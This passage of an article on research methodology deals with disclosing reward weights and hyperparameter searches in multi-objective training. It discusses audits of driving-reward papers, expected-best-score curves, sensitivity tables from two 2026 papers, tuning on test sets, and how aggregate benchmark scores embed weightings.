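The first item has to include abandoned runs, because every setting that could have been chosen adds to the selection bias. For the second, the most useful figure is each component's typical standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. Multiplying it by the component's weight gives a rough measure of how strongly the component influenced training, and developers can record it with almost no extra effort. The selection rule matters as much as the data, because a developer who promises only "the best trade-off" could defend any of the five factuality settings afterwards, since none of them dominates another.

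Most developers already have this information when they finish a project. Only repeated training runs add much expense.

### What researchers report at present

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, its discount factor, the conditions that end a drive and the length of a time step. The reviewers got the other nine papers' missing details by writing to their authors. Eight teams also explained how they had designed their rewards. All had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or components by trial and error until the system drove acceptably.

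With a complete description, readers can check what the weights imply. In an earlier version of the paper, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for nine of the ten rewards. They compared leaving a car parked with a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination, and seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. They then calculated the probability of success, p, at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

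reward for staying parked = p × reward for a successful trip + (1 − p) × reward for a crash

With made-up rewards of 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −90 for a crash, driving and staying parked score equally on average when the probability of success, p, is 0.9. Driving scores higher if fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. By the researchers' rough estimate, even under the most cautious of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score as well as one that stayed parked. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

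An audit in language research had a similar result. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a major 2018 conference against their own checklist for reporting experiments. None reported everything on the list.

Both audits predate the current methods of training language models on several rewards. More recently, the PRISM paper leaves out the baseline weights and the ENCORE paper doesn't explain τ, but these examples don't show how common such omissions are today.

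### Showing how much searching a result took

A best score is hard to interpret without knowing how many settings the developer tried. Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected best validation score for each search budget. A researcher first draws N settings at random, trains a model with each, and records the scores. For a budget of n settings, the estimate is

expected best of n = Σ v·[P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

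The sum runs over the different scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of the N scores that are at or below v. The part in brackets is the probability that v is the highest of n scores drawn at random.

Suppose five weight settings for method A give win rates of 50%, 51%, 52%, 52% and 53%, and five settings for method B give 40%, 44%, 50%, 55% and 58%. With a budget of two settings, the probability that method B's best score is 58% is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. Weighting each of method B's scores by its probability of being the best gives an expected best of 53.2%.

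| Settings tried | Method A, expected best | Method B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 52.7% | 56.6% |

Method A is better for someone who can do only one training run, and method B is better for everyone else. Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they tried 50 settings for each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple method, had higher expected accuracy in searches of up to about ten settings, and a neural network did better in longer searches. Similarly, a reward with many weights may beat a simpler one only after a long search.

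*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula's estimates are slightly too low on average, because it allows the same setting to be drawn twice, which wastes part of the budget. If the two settings must differ, the chance of including method B's best one rises from 0.36 to 0.40, and the expected best rises to 54.1%. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 settings, the error reversed the order of two classifiers at budgets of 20 or more. The paper also found that 95% confidence intervals calculated with the bootstrap, a common method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20.

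Correcting the bias does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. Dodge and colleagues suggest that low variance matters too. The bias shrinks when n is well below N, so the curve is most trustworthy there.

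This method assumes random draws, so developers who choose reward weights often can't use it. They usually pick a few settings deliberately, or use the first results to decide what to try next, and in those cases a complete table of results is more informative. The curve also includes luck, because the expected best score would rise with the budget even if every setting were equally good. That rise would equal the selection bias described earlier. A developer who publishes such a curve still needs a score on fresh questions.

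### Results under other weights

Two papers from 2026 include tables that show how their results change with the weights. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on data-science tasks. While an agent works, it sees a reward that combines predictive performance (weight 0.55), planning (0.15) and code quality (0.30). This reward guides the agent but isn't used to train it. The researchers score the final result separately on hidden data, on a scale where 0 means no better than a simple baseline and 1 means as good as a strong reference solution.

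A partial repeat of the experiment tested 14 other weightings, using one model, five tasks and four ways of organizing the work. The table gives the final quality for six of the 15 weightings.

| Weights (performance, planning, code) | Average of all four ways | Fixed order of steps | Agent chooses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.30 (default) | 0.521 | 0.576 | 0.606 |
| Equal | 0.525 | 0.632 | 0.617 |
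| 0.30, 0.15, 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.648 | 0.596 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.531 | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.509 | 0.612 | 0.559 |
| 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.529 | 0.648 | 0.674 |

The overall average ranged from 0.496 to 0.550 across all 15 weightings, and none of the alternatives differed significantly from the default. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.05 in each direction, so modest effects remain possible.

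Readers can also use the complete table to check the paper's main finding, that agents do best when they choose the order of the steps themselves. This held under the default weights, but the fixed order scored higher under seven of the 14 alternatives. Each of these figures averages only 30 attempts, so the reversals may be noise. The main experiment, with 480 attempts for each way of working, found a much clearer difference, 0.754 against 0.655, but only with the default weights. Tsymbalov and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the ranking holds under every weighting.

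The researchers also argue that they cannot have chosen the default weighting for its results, because it was not the best in the table. This is weak evidence, because if 15 weightings are about equally good, each would come first in a new comparison only about one time in 15, even one originally picked for a high score. Their statement that they fixed the weights before the comparison is more persuasive, and a dated record would let readers confirm it.

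In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026), a large cloud model redesigns a smaller assistant to run on the user's own hardware. Some of the changes involve training with a reward for accuracy (weight 0.5) and penalties for energy (0.1), delay (0.1) and cost (0.3). The researchers express each penalty in standard deviations, so the weights don't depend on the choice of units, such as joules or kilowatt-hours for energy.

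Across ten weight settings on a programming benchmark, accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 85.4%, compared with 48.5% before the redesign, so the large gain doesn't depend on the weights. The differences between settings are harder to interpret. With the default weights, accuracy was 83.0%, and repeating the search with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Keeping the best of five searches raised accuracy to 85.1%, almost as high as the 85.4% from rewarding accuracy alone.

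Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the default as giving up 2.4 points of accuracy for better energy use, speed and cost. But their table gives only the accuracy of the ten settings, so readers can't see how much the assistant gained on the other three objectives. Such a table needs a column for every weighted objective.

### A model report for the factuality study

The table applies the seven items to the study by Chen and colleagues, which is a good example because it is more open than most.

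| Item | What the paper discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and results | Five settings, each with precision, correct claims, unsupported claims and win rate | Whether there were others (it mentions early experiments without giving their weights), and separate benchmark results for four of the five |
| Scale and normalization | The full reward formula; each answer's reward is compared with the average of a group of four, without dividing by the standard deviation | How much each component varied during training |
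| Selection data and rule | Results for all five settings on the six benchmarks used for the headline scores | A separate selection set, or a rule fixed in advance |
| Runs and uncertainty | The number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the hardware | Seeds, repeated training runs and error bars |
| Graders | The claim checkers and judges for both training and evaluation | A comparison with human judgements, which the researchers list as a limitation |
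| Reason for the choice | λ = 0 suits a preference for accurate, direct answers, and λ = 0.01 suits a preference for detail | Why the main model follows the first preference |
| Results under other weights | A statement that the main conclusions also hold at λ = 0.01 with μ = 0.1, and a discussion of the win rates below 50% at the other three settings | Results for any value of μ other than 0 and 0.1 |

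The researchers have also released their training code and data, so another team could fill some of these gaps by training the models again.

A developer could put the most important items into a short summary like this one:

> We compared five weight settings on the same six benchmarks we use for our main results. All five raised precision by at least 22 points over the base model, but only two won more than half the comparisons with it. We chose the setting with the highest win rate, 54.4%. Its precision is 68.1%, and its answers contain 29.0 correct claims on average. The most precise setting reached 74.5% and 38.3 correct claims but won only 36.9% of comparisons.

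A reader can calculate from these sentences that the developer gave up 6.4 points of precision and about nine correct claims per answer for 17.5 points of win rate. The claim that the researchers chose the setting for its win rate is an assumption for this example and doesn't come from the paper. A complete summary would also give the number of training runs per setting.

### Is tuning on the test set acceptable if developers disclose it?

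Machine-learning textbooks often forbid tuning on the test set. In theory, a hyperparameter is just another parameter of the model, so choosing it on test data amounts to training on that data. Fregonara and colleagues note that, on an extreme view, this is academic fraud. They also show how misleading a score can be when a model has unlimited access to the test data. Models they trained directly on that data reached at least 98.9% accuracy.

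A few reward weights give a developer much less freedom to fit the test than millions of parameters do. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set had mostly small effects, and they want researchers to report it instead of hiding it. Benchmark organizers sometimes withhold the official test answers, which leaves researchers with one labelled set for both tuning and reporting. The published code of several well-known image models even calls its validation data the "test" set. If admitting to test tuning invites an accusation of fraud, researchers have a reason to keep quiet, and readers then can't correct for it.

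The ban mainly protects people who see only the score, for example on a leaderboard or in an abstract. If everyone obeys it, those readers can interpret every score the same way. Disclosure helps people who read further, because they can use the number of settings and questions to calculate an upper limit on the selection bias, such as the 1.5 points in the earlier audit of the factuality study. But a note in an appendix does little good if the main table compares a tuned score with the untuned scores of rival models.

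Choosing reward weights on the test benchmark is reasonable if the developer discloses it, tries few settings, reports them all, and claims a gain much larger than the bias this could introduce. The rise in precision in the factuality study meets these conditions if the five settings were the only ones tried. A claim that depends on a few points, such as a win rate just above 50%, should be tested on new questions. In both cases, the developer should disclose the tuning beside the score, perhaps in a column heading such as "weights chosen on this benchmark".

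### A single score is also a weighting

The overall score of an established benchmark suite depends on how its makers chose to combine the results, and that choice can decide which model looks better. A developer might still find seven items too many and prefer the overall score, because it is simpler to compare and seems fairer when the developer did not choose how to combine the results.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues average eight benchmarks equally, although the smallest has 15 tasks and the largest have 100. A task in the smallest benchmark therefore counts almost seven times as much as one in the largest. The table compares their average with one in which every task counts equally. Qwen3.5-122B is the best model they ran locally, and the table's other three models run in the cloud.

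| Model | Every benchmark counts equally | Every task counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 78.9% | 82.4% |

The local model is ahead of Gemini under the first average and behind it under the second, and its gap with Claude grows from 3.2 to 4.8 points. Neither average is more neutral, since counting benchmarks equally treats each kind of work as equally important, while counting tasks equally gives larger benchmarks more weight.

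How missing results are counted is another hidden weighting. In the main GRACE-DS experiment, agents working without a prescribed structure often failed to produce a valid result. This way of working ranks last of seven, with an average quality of 0.527, when failures count as zero, but third, with 0.762, when they are left out. Tsymbalov and colleagues publish both averages and use the one that counts failures as their main measure, which makes sense for a company that needs a usable result every time.

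The same problem arises when a score combines different objectives. In the factuality study, a benchmark that gave precision and win rate equal weight would rank the main model first. If precision counted for more than about 73% of the score, the setting with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0 would come first, even though it lost most of its comparisons with the base model.

A fixed overall score still has the advantage that a developer can't change its weights after seeing the results. It also limits the number of ways a developer can claim a record, and Allouah and Duchi found that such a limit can help protect a reused benchmark. Developers can keep these advantages by naming the overall score in advance and publishing the separate results beside it, so that readers can apply their own weights.

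Knox and colleagues suggest going further and expressing every objective in money, which would make the exchange rates between objectives explicit. Some of these prices already exist for driving. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Prices would be harder to set for a language model's answers, since a correct claim about a drug dose can be worth far more than one about a film's release date.
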